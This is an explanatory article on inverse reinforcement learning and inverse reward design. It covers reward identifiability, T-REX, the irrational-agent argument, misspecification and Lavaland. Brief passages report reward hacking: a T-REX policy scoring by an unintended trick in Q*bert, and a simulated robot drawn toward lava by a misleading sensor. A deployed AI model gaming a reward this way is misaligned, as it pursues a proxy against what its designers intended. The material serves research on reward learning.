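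### Two explanations for one toll

Maximum entropy settles how to spread probability over routes, but it can still leave the weights open. Suppose a driver can choose between a free road and a toll road that saves 4 minutes and costs 2 dollars, and takes the toll road 80% of the time. Let a be the weight on each minute saved, and let b be the weight that counts against each dollar spent. The reward of the toll road exceeds that of the free road by 4a − 2b, so

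sigmoid(4a − 2b) = 0.8, which means 4a − 2b = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386.

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. These weights all fit the recorded trips:

| a (per minute saved) | b (per dollar spent) | Takes the toll road at 2 dollars | Takes it at 6 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.347 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 0.507 | 80% | about 35% |
| 0.277 | −0.139 | 80% | about 87% |

With the weights in the top row, the driver does not care about money. With those in the middle row, a minute is worth about $1.18 to the driver, and with those in the bottom row, the driver likes paying tolls. A thousand more trips at the same price would make the estimate of the 80% more precise but would not help anyone choose between the rows.

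Learning algorithms often break such ties by preferring small weights, which can make matters worse. Minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values selects the top row, so the learned reward treats money as irrelevant. Ziebart and colleagues' training procedure has a similar tendency. Minimising the sum of the squared weights selects the bottom row, which most people's prior beliefs about money would immediately rule out. Neither preference is based on how people feel about tolls.

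A single price change is far more informative. If the toll rises to 6 dollars and the driver takes the toll road 35% of the time, then 4a − 6b = ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.619. Subtracting one equation from the other gives b ≈ 0.50, so a ≈ 0.60. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea by selecting the conditions under which the learner observes the expert. Ordinary recordings contain only the choices that drivers happened to face. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes IRL as inherently ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same optimal policy.

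### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied IRL to a worldwide road network with 200 million states, training on 110 million recorded trips. At this scale, inferring a reward has a practical advantage over copying, because a copying policy has to learn what to do at each junction for each possible destination. With an inferred reward, each road segment can have a single number, which an ordinary search program can use to find the best route to any destination.

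Barnes and colleagues began training the reward from a hand-tuned formula that combined travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The formula serves as a prior, so the model does not have to learn from the trips that people dislike long journeys. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the hand-tuned formula predicted 42.8% of car trips correctly and the inferred reward 49.6%, a relative gain they report as 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in a smaller set of cities, the gain was 24.1%.

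Results from nine cities show where the improvement in car routes came from:

| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned formula | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| Neural network plus a separate term for each road segment | 50.3% |

The worldwide model has about 360 million separate terms, and adding them produced more than half of the total gain. A term for one street in Nottingham carries no information about a street in Cairo or a new road in Nottingham.

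Some of these terms may not represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map listed a segment as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, so the hand-tuned formula sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The inferred reward corrected this by giving the gated segment a large bonus. Drivers presumably don't prefer roads with gates, and the bonus only cancels a mistake in the map. This improves the directions, but if someone started locking the gate, the bonus would still send drivers to it.

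Barnes and colleagues took their training and test trips from the same two weeks and separated them by date, so the main results concern new trips on familiar roads. Performance dropped when they tested rewards outside the regions where those rewards were learned. They interpret the drop as a sign of local preferences, but it could also mean that the rewards relied on quirks of the local road network or map.

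The trips come from people who were using the app's navigation mode, so their routes probably reflect the app's suggestions as well as their own tastes. Barnes and colleagues filtered out poor routes, but they acknowledge that the model will still learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer.

### Tests on unfamiliar roads

A reward for choosing a route transfers more easily than one for steering through traffic, where the shape of the road and the behaviour of other cars both matter. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* warns that inferred rewards may not transfer to different road layouts or traffic densities. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) ran policies from several IRL methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, on an unfamiliar stretch of highway and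 published videos of the results.

Some recent tests of generalisation are less demanding. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses maximum entropy IRL to create realistic traffic for testing self-driving cars. It sorts highway drivers into normal, cautious and aggressive groups and infers a reward for each. In its generalisation test, simulated cars with the normal style reached the end of the road 91% of the time, compared with about 30% for behavioural cloning. But all 13 recordings came from the same map, with the first eleven used for training and the last two for testing, so the test involved new drivers on a road already seen in training.

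The comparison with cloning is also weaker evidence about the inferred reward than it seems. When Wang and colleagues trained one car at a time among recorded traffic, the normal style succeeded only 64% of the time. Training all the cars together raised this to 91%.

The aggressive reward was inferred from only seven vehicles. Oddly, all three rewards give a positive weight to sideways acceleration, which, taken at face value, means that even cautious drivers enjoy it. The features did not include collisions or leaving the road, so the inferred rewards did not penalize either. Wang and colleagues partly blame this omission for the failure of one of their comparison methods, which trained on such a reward using only recorded data and almost never reached the end of the road. Good drivers rarely crash, so their recordings offer little evidence of how bad they think a crash would be.

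*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mostly leaves safety to a search program rather than the inferred reward. In this system, built at the self-driving company Motional, the search program proposes a set of safe manoeuvres and an IRL model picks the most human-like one. The model learned from 1,360 hours of human driving, using the maximum entropy formula with the proposed manoeuvres in place of routes. In an earlier system that relied more heavily on such a model, the safety driver had to take over several times. The new system drove more than 500 miles on public roads around Las Vegas, and Tomov and colleagues judged that it struck the best overall balance between safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness. Those drives tested the search program and the inferred reward together, and only in one metropolitan area, so they do not show how the reward would perform in another city.

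Other recent systems rely less on human drivers to define good driving. *DriveZero* (2026) trains its driving policy on simulated driving produced by reinforcement learning instead of on human trajectories, so that the policy can outperform the recorded drivers. The reward model in *IRL-VLA* (2025) learns to predict the scores given by a formula that people designed, with separate terms for collisions, traffic lights and so on, even though "IRL" stands for inverse reinforcement learning.

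*DriveReward* (2026) also trains a reward model to predict a rule-based score, then uses that model, without retraining it, to train a policy on a different driving benchmark. The policy's driving score rose from 40.2 to 51.4. This is good evidence that a learned reward can remain useful outside the data it was trained on. It is weaker evidence for IRL, because the predicted score comes from written rules rather than from how people drive.

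## What demonstrations cannot settle, even in unlimited number

Longer recordings would solve some problems in learning to drive, but they would not remove the ambiguity of the reward. Even if a learner had watched an expert long enough to know exactly how likely the expert is to take each action in each state, and also knew where each action leads, it still could not work out the reward.

Ng and Russell observed in their 2000 paper that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. With weights of zero, for example, every way of driving is optimal. Any other constant reward also explains any behaviour, but constant rewards give a learner no guidance.

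The zero reward still fits the demonstrations because the learner assumes only that the expert's actions are optimal, and nothing about how much worse the other actions are. Another common assumption is that the expert is entropy-regularised, meaning that it earns a bonus for varying its choices in addition to the reward. This expert takes better actions more often but takes every action with some probability, much as in the maximum entropy model of taxi routes. These probabilities give information about how much better one action is than another. Under this assumption, a reward of zero fits only an expert who takes every action equally often.

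### One free number for each state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible for such an expert. If the weight on the bonus (the temperature) is 1, they are the rewards of the form

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The discount factor γ determines how much the expert cares about the future, so with γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much as an immediate one. The function v assigns each state a number, and E[v(s′)] is the average of that number over the states the action may lead to. The formula fits the expert's behaviour whatever numbers v assigns. Each choice of v is a different assumption about how much reward the expert expects from each state onwards. Behaviour alone cannot show which assumption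 is correct, because the expert may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert chooses each action half the time in both states. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693. These are two of the rewards that fit:

| Action | Flat reward, v = (0, 0) | Deposit reward, v = (10, 0) |
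|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Move from A to B | −0.693 | 9.307 |
| Stay in B | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Move from B to A | −0.693 | −9.693 |

For example, the deposit reward for moving from A to B is −0.693 + 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 9.307. Returning to A gives −9.693, yet the expert still chooses as if by tossing a coin, because the reward works like a refundable deposit. Choosing to be in A on the next step subtracts 9 from the reward, and the expert then gets 10 back, whatever it does next. At a discount factor of 0.9, getting 10 one step later is worth exactly 9 now, so the deposit never affects a decision.

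There are four rewards to infer, but the expert's behaviour gives only two independent numbers, because the probabilities of "stay" and "move" add up to 1 in each state. Two numbers are therefore left undetermined, one for each state. Cao and colleagues show that one number per state is left undetermined for any number of states and actions.

The two rewards lead to different behavior if the door between A and B jams, so that "move" leaves the expert in the same place. With the flat reward, the expert still chooses each action half the time. With the deposit reward, trying to leave A still earns 9.307, compared with 0.307 for staying. The expert ends up in A either way, so it tries the jammed door with a probability of sigmoid(9), or about 99.99%.

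Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward used only for imitation does not have to match the expert's real intentions. Either reward will therefore do for imitation while the door works, but predicting what the expert will do after the door jams requires the right one.

### What a second setting reveals

The jammed door also helps identify the right reward, just as a change in the toll did for the driver choosing between two roads. If the expert still chooses each action half the time after the door jams, this rules out the deposit reward and every other reward in which v(A) and v(B) differ. Only the flat reward plus any constant remains, and a constant does not affect behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two experts have the same reward and their settings differ enough, their behaviour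 determines the reward up to a constant.

Changing the discount factor can be enough. Suppose a second expert with the same reward uses the working door but has a discount factor of 0.5. The 10 that comes back one step later is now worth only 5, which is less than the 9 given up to get it. This expert leaves A about 98% of the time under the deposit reward, but still half the time under the flat reward.

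*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns the requirement that the settings "differ enough" into a condition a computer can check. Each setting has one unknown value per state, so two settings with two states each give four unknowns. The condition then requires three independent equations, one fewer than the number of unknowns, because nothing can determine the constant. The jammed door and the change of discount factor both meet this condition.

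Meeting the condition is not enough in practice if the experts differ only slightly. If the second expert's discount factor is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the deposit reward predicts that this expert will leave A about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the flat reward. In principle, this is still enough to tell the two rewards apart, but doing so with any confidence would take well over a thousand recorded choices. A small error in the learner's knowledge of where the actions lead could also hide the difference.

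A learner cannot recover some parts of a reward, however many experts it observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for settings with an exogenous variable, which changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does. A person who loves sunshine and one who hates it will behave identically if neither can do anything about the weather and it affects nothing else they care about. This ambiguity is often harmless, because a machine that cannot change the weather either does not need to know which weather the person prefers. It matters if the machine can choose whether the person lives in Spain or Norway.

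### Assumptions that stand in for a second setting

Without a second setting, a learner can instead restrict the rewards it considers, for instance by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. In the example, this forces v(A) and v(B) to be equal, so the learner chooses the flat reward without anyone having to jam the door. But if the expert's true reward is the deposit reward, that choice is wrong, and the learner cannot detect the mistake from the expert's original behaviour.

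Rolland and colleagues analyse a more flexible restriction, in which the reward is a weighted sum of given features, as in Abbeel and Ng's simulated highway. With fewer features, the weights are easier to identify, but the list is more likely to omit something the expert cares about.

The ambiguity is worse if the expert's reward can change over time, because there is then a free number for each state at each step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) proposes two ways to narrow the choice. The first, a sparsity assumption, is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. The paper's algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour before starting a new one. It is proven to find the smallest number of changes. The second, a rank assumption, is that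 a small number of features, not known in advance, make up the rewards at all times. This is harder to solve exactly, so the paper uses an approximation.

Both assumptions are plausible for many tasks, and they make the inferred reward easier to understand. But they can only select among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. If an expert's priorities shift at every step, the sparse explanation will be wrong, even though it is simpler.

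### Learning from ranked failures

All these results assume that the expert is good at the task, apart from some randomness. If the demonstrations are poor, optimizing a reward that makes them look nearly optimal will reproduce their faults. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) avoids this with T-REX, a method that looks for a reward that explains someone's ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Any pair of demonstrations with unequal ranks rules out the zero reward, under which both would earn the same total.

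T-REX repeatedly draws a short clip from each of two demonstrations and labels the clip from the higher-ranked one as better. A neural network gives each moment in a clip a reward, and the clip's score is the sum of these rewards. The network learns from the labels through the Bradley–Terry formula, like other reward models. A second learner then searches for a policy that maximizes this reward.

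Brown and colleagues tested the method on eight Atari games. For each game, partly trained programs produced 12 demonstrations, which the researchers ranked by the true score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the network, so it had to estimate progress from the rest of the screen.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 |
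| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX outperformed its best demonstration in seven of the eight games, which is strong evidence that a learner can outperform the examples it learns from. The comparison slightly favors T-REX, because each of its figures is the best average from three training runs. Two methods that imitate the demonstrator did not beat the best demonstration in any game.

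A high score does not prove that the inferred reward was right. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly, yet the policy found a way to score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a method that none of the demonstrations showed. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the poor demonstrations. How they paired clips may also have contributed, since the better clip never started earlier in its game than the worse one. The network could therefore have matched many of the labels by rewarding whatever tends to appear late in a game.

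Most tasks have no true score to rank demonstrations by. When crowd workers compared the same Atari demonstrations instead, they agreed with the true ranking on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. Using their rankings, T-REX still surpassed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. When tested on recordings of novice human players ranked by true score, it beat the best recording in three of five games.

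As long as the door works, even a perfect ranking of every possible policy would fit both the flat reward and the deposit reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, draw on a proof that two rewards produce the same ranking of policies if they differ only by this kind of deposit.

### When the expert may be irrational

T-REX can surpass its demonstrators because someone ranks their attempts from worse to better. Without those rankings, a learner has to work out which actions reveal what a person wants and which are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can never distinguish the two.

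One way to model a person is as a reward combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. A learner sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. But for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Without assumptions about the planner, the behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward.

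Suppose someone drinks tea instead of coffee every morning. Perhaps tea has a reward of 2, coffee has a reward of 1, and the person rationally picks the higher. Or perhaps tea has a reward of −2, coffee has a reward of −1, and the person is anti-rational and always picks the lower. Both explanations predict tea. Reversing the rewards and the person's rationality together preserves every choice in every setting, so observing the person elsewhere does not help here, although it did with the jammed door. The same is true of noisy choices. In the version of the Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability β, changing the sign of β and of all the rewards leaves every probability the same.

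A natural response is that the anti-rational explanation is absurdly contrived, and that a learner should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, because the program only needs to flip two signs. Other strange explanations are simpler than any realistic one:

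| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what the person does | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Each of these explanations requires little more than a description of the person's behaviour. A realistic explanation has to reproduce the same behaviour and also separate desires from errors. For example, seeing an irrelevant number may change how much people offer for a product. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

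The argument is weakened by the fact that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Their claim that realistic explanations are complex is also a conjecture, supported by informal arguments. The problem of the reversed reward does not depend on that conjecture, and it is serious by itself because a machine that inferred the opposite of a person's reward would work towards whatever the person least wants.

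Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that a learner needs some of them too.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. If she wants money, she has presumably worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has presumably concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Calling is rational under either reward, even though the two are exact opposites. Her reasoning would show which reward she has, if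 an observer could tell which parts are about the cards and which are about Bob.

### Assuming near-rationality or learning the biases

The most common normative assumption is that people are nearly rational and that their mistakes are random. This rules out the anti-rational tea drinker but fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose someone sets a 6 a.m. alarm every evening, then switches it off and sleeps in on nine mornings out of ten. A learner that assumes mistakes are random will infer that the reward for sleeping in exceeds the reward for getting up by ln 9, or about 2.2. A longer record will make the learner more confident of this, even though setting the alarm every evening suggests that the person wants to get up.

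Researchers can build particular biases into the model of the expert. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future by the same factor at each step. Skalse and Abate note that behavioural research supports hyperbolic discounting instead, in which immediate rewards count disproportionately. A learner using that model can infer that the person wants to get up but finds the bed hard to resist in the morning. But researchers then need to know which biases to include and how strong they are.

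Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. One approach is to learn how people plan from tasks where the reward is known, then use that planner to infer rewards elsewhere. Another is to start with a planner that is close to rational and adapt it to the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early version a promising first try. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner and the reward in separate steps involves significant practical difficulties.

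This reply is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because known rewards are information that behaviour does not contain, and starting close to rationality is a normative assumption. The practical question is how few known rewards, or how weak an assumption about rationality, would be enough.

A bias that the learner understands can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with a larger reward in one place and a smaller reward in another. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of where the larger reward is, so the learner cannot tell its location from that choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer where it is, but only if it knows that the person is an optimist.

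### Small errors in the model of the expert

No model of human behaviour will be entirely accurate, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate prove that there is often no such guarantee. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order.

If the learner misjudges how random the expert's choices are, the error is harmless, because it scales all reward differences by the same factor and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. But if the learner is wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, however slightly, the distance can reach 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

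The two-state example shows how this can happen. The expert has the flat reward and a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner might settle on a reward that subtracts 890 for being in A on the next step and adds 1,000 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.89 these amounts cancel out, so the reward fits the expert's coin-tossing perfectly. At the true factor of 0.9, the 1,000 is worth 900, which leaves a net gain of 10. An entropy-regularised robot with this reward and the true discount factor would choose A more than 99.99% of the time, although the expert has no preference for A. If the error in the discount factor were smaller, larger amounts would have the same effect.

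A learner need not choose such an extreme reward, and a learner that favors small reward values would avoid it. The theorems describe the worst case among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, not what a typical algorithm will find. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of these results, as long as the true reward remains in the set. They also suggest that a less demanding measure of distance might allow weaker guarantees.

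Small errors in the observed behaviour can have similar effects. If an expert chooses one option 50.1% of the time and the learner's estimate is 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite preference. This does little harm if the expert barely cares which option is chosen. But a person who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly can choose that option just as often, and a machine that then always pursues the wrong one could do real damage.

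Experimental results are somewhat more hopeful than the worst case. According to Skalse and Abate, *Human irrationality* found that wrong models of the expert can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. Better psychological models are therefore worth having, even if they cannot guarantee that the inferred reward is correct. Skalse and Abate also recommend inspecting inferred rewards carefully, combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence, and using methods that act cautiously in case the reward is wrong.

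## Reading a written reward as a clue to the intended one

Designers write rewards with particular situations in mind, so a machine may need to infer what they intended even when it has a written reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet mostly dirt paths and grass lawns, so her reward encourages it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass where possible. If the robot then comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, it may drive straight in to maximise that reward.

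Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about the true reward, and interprets it in light of the setting Alice wrote it for. She presumably chose it because it led to good behaviour on dirt and grass. A reward that also penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so her choice isn't evidence that she is indifferent to lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech, which also depends on the alternatives that were available. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

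### The probability of writing a particular reward

As in Abbeel and Ng's highway experiment, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights Alice writes and M̃ the training setting, which is the map she has in mind. IRD assumes that

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w*·φ(ξ)]), with routes ξ drawn from π(ξ | w̃, M̃).

Here φ(ξ) contains the feature totals of a route ξ, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The policy π gives the probability that a robot maximising w̃ on the training map takes each route, according to the maximum entropy formula. E[w*·φ(ξ)] is the average true reward of those routes, so the true weights are used to score the routes that the written weights produce. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, β represents reliability, here Alice's skill as a designer.

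The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, the robot must divide by the normalising constant, which sums over every proxy Alice could have written, just as Z in the maximum entropy formula sums over every route. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose Alice's map offers two routes to the target, one over 5 squares of dirt and the other over 3 squares of grass. Each square of dirt has a weight of −1, and lava has a weight of 0 because she has not thought of it. Alice is choosing between −1 and −3 for each square of grass. With −1, the robot would cross the grass, for a total of −3. She writes −3, so the grass route totals −9 and the robot takes the dirt route, which totals −5.

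The table shows four possible true rewards, which the robot considers equally plausible at the start. For simplicity, β is 1 and the robot always takes the best route.

| True weight on grass | True weight on lava | Prior | Chance that Alice writes −3 for grass | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −10 | 25% | 98.2% | 44.6% |
| −3 | +10 | 25% | 98.2% | 44.6% |
| −1 | −10 | 25% | 11.9% | 5.4% |
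| −1 | +10 | 25% | 11.9% | 5.4% |

In the first row, the true reward is −5 for the dirt route and −9 for the grass route, so the chance that Alice writes the weight that leads to dirt is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹), or 98.2%. In the third row, the true reward for the grass route is −3, so the chance is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 11.9%. The probability that the true weight on grass is −3 therefore rises from 50% to 89%. Neither route crosses lava, so its true weight doesn't affect the calculation, and the probability that lava is bad stays at its prior of 50%. It would stay there even if Alice had written a large bonus for lava, because the bonus would have had no effect on her map.

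### Pretend demonstrations

All the evidence in this example comes from the normalising constant. The dirt route is worth −5 in every row, so the numerator is always e⁻⁵. The rows differ only in how good the robot's behaviour would have been if Alice had written the other weight. More generally, inference without the constant would favour rewards that assign high values to every behaviour.

The constant is easy to calculate for two proxies. But 50 features with ten possible weights each give 10⁵⁰ proxies, and the robot would have to solve a planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it leads to. It would also have to repeat the sum over proxies for every true reward it considers.

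Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One computes the sum over a random sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

P(w | w̃) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃) / (sum of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all routes ξ)^β.

Here φ̃ is the average feature totals of the robot's behaviour when it follows Alice's written reward on the training map, and the formula assumes a uniform prior. This is the formula for maximum entropy IRL with β demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do on the training map under the written reward, then infers a reward as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The better the robot believes Alice is at designing rewards, the larger β is. In the example above, where β is 1 and each proxy leads to a different route, this gives exactly the same probabilities as the full calculation.

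The approximation shows that Alice's numbers matter only through the behaviour they produce on her map. IRD therefore has the same ambiguity as demonstrations, but it uses the remaining uncertainty to decide where the robot should be careful, rather than trying to choose a single reward.

### Planning for the worst case

Suppose the robot faces a new map, where it can cross either 6 squares of dirt or 2 squares of dirt and 1 of lava.

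| How the robot scores a route | Dirt only | Dirt and lava |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's reward, taken literally | −6 | −2 |
| Average of the possible rewards | −6 | −2 |
| Worst of the sampled rewards | −6 | −12 |

The possible weights on lava, −10 and +10, average to 0, so averaging doesn't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward amounts to planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty the robot has just worked out. Their robot instead draws a set of rewards from its probability distribution and chooses the route whose worst score across those rewards is highest. As long as at least one sampled reward has −10 for lava, the robot stays on the dirt.

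The robot can pick the worst reward for the whole route or for each square separately. Picking it for each square is more cautious, because the robot can assume the worst about lava under one reward and the worst about grass under another. This worked substantially better in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that it helps when the number of samples is limited, because a single sampled reward needs to capture the worst case for only one type of terrain when the choice is made per square.

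Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the designer happens to encode standing still as zero on every feature, standing still scores 0 under every reward, and the robot moves only if moving scores above 0 under all of them. The best reference point in the comparison was the robot's average feature totals on the training map, which makes the robot default to familiar behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this result to the similarity between the training and test maps and expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

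### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a simulated grid of squares. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared robots that used IRD with robots that took the proxy literally, and measured the fraction of runs in which each robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, as in the example above, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A second version models reward hacking with two sensors, each of which has three features, for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always give matching readings on the training map, but on the test map the first reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. If the proxy relies on the second sensor, a robot that follows it literally may head for the lava. A reward based on the first sensor would explain Alice's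 choice equally well, so the worst-case planner goes to a target that both sensors recognise, without ever learning which sensor is correct.

In the harder version, the robot observes 50 numbers for each square instead of terrain features. The numbers are drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The intended proxy is +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer can fit a linear formula that predicts these rewards from 1,000 sample observations, or train a classifier to label each square and attach the rewards to the labels. None of the samples show lava, so both methods give lava an arbitrary score.

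Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the fractions in a bar chart, without exact figures. In both simple versions, the IRD robots reliably avoided lava and entered it less often than the literal ones. The results with the linear formula were much the same. With the classifier, every method did worse. The literal robot was fairly likely to meet a lava square that the classifier had labelled as a target. IRD did worse because the labels are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. It had to find a linear reward that reproduced the robot's behaviour and, at the same time, work out how uncertain that reward was.

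This experiment directly tests performance in a changed setting, and it supports the main claim that the same inference can guard against both a forgotten hazard and a misleading feature. But the only measure was whether the robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning method by comparing several on the two simple versions, which may make the results on those versions look slightly better than they would on a new problem.

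### Gold, colours and fireproof robots

A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things. In the example, it would have stayed on the dirt even if the true weight on lava had been +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold", and suggest that it use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is a good approximation to the true one. Suppose the robot perceives each square as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of three colours probably cannot express that dirt is fine, grass is slightly bad and lava is terrible, so the robot would be choosing among rewards that are all wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards. They also treated the designer's errors as independent, whereas real designers may make the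 same mistake systematically, and their experiments included no human designers.

IRD also depends on knowing which setting the designer had in mind. If Alice had deliberately left lava's weight at 0 because her robot is fireproof, a robot that knew only about the lava-free map would wrongly disregard her judgement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that, for a given true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment, so the absence of lava from Alice's map would not be a reason to distrust her weight on lava.

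### Asking the designer to choose

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) replace the single written reward with a series of questions. In their example, Alice is designing a program that buys plane tickets. She wants cheap flights, but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best ticket in her training set, a 7-dollar nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one, so it later buys one she doesn't want.

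IRD would not solve this problem, because it would conclude only that the nonstop flight was best in the training set, which doesn't show how Alice feels about flying overnight. Active IRD asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would make the program buy a 6-dollar overnight ticket, and the other an 8-dollar daytime ticket. Neither is her favourite, but when she chooses the second reward, the program learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

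Asking the designer to choose from short lists of rewards reveals how they rank the inferior options. If Alice never makes mistakes, a single choice among five rewards has five possible answers, but enough pairwise questions can distinguish all 120 possible rankings. Short lists also make the normalising constant easy to compute, since it sums over only the listed rewards.

To choose a question, the program calculates its uncertainty about Alice's answer, then subtracts the uncertainty it expects would remain given her true reward. This favours questions whose answers the program cannot predict but Alice can give confidently. She can also set one or a few weights while the program holds the others fixed.

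Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing flights and navigating a grid with hot and cold objects. The designers answered 20 questions about one training environment, and the program then used its average inferred reward to plan in 100 new ones. Full IRD, which offers every reward at once, did better at first, but even randomly chosen short lists outperformed it after as few as five questions. With carefully chosen lists, the program did better still and often recovered the true reward completely.

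These conditions were favourable because the simulated designers made errors exactly as the inference method modelled them, with the same β, and the true reward was normally among the candidates. The second condition mattered in an experiment where the true reward included interactions between features. The method could still infer this reward from questions about simple linear rewards, as long as the candidates included such interactions. When the candidates were all linear, the method assigned high probability to its answer but performed poorly in new environments. Worst-case planning would offer little protection, because every sampled reward would leave out the interactions.

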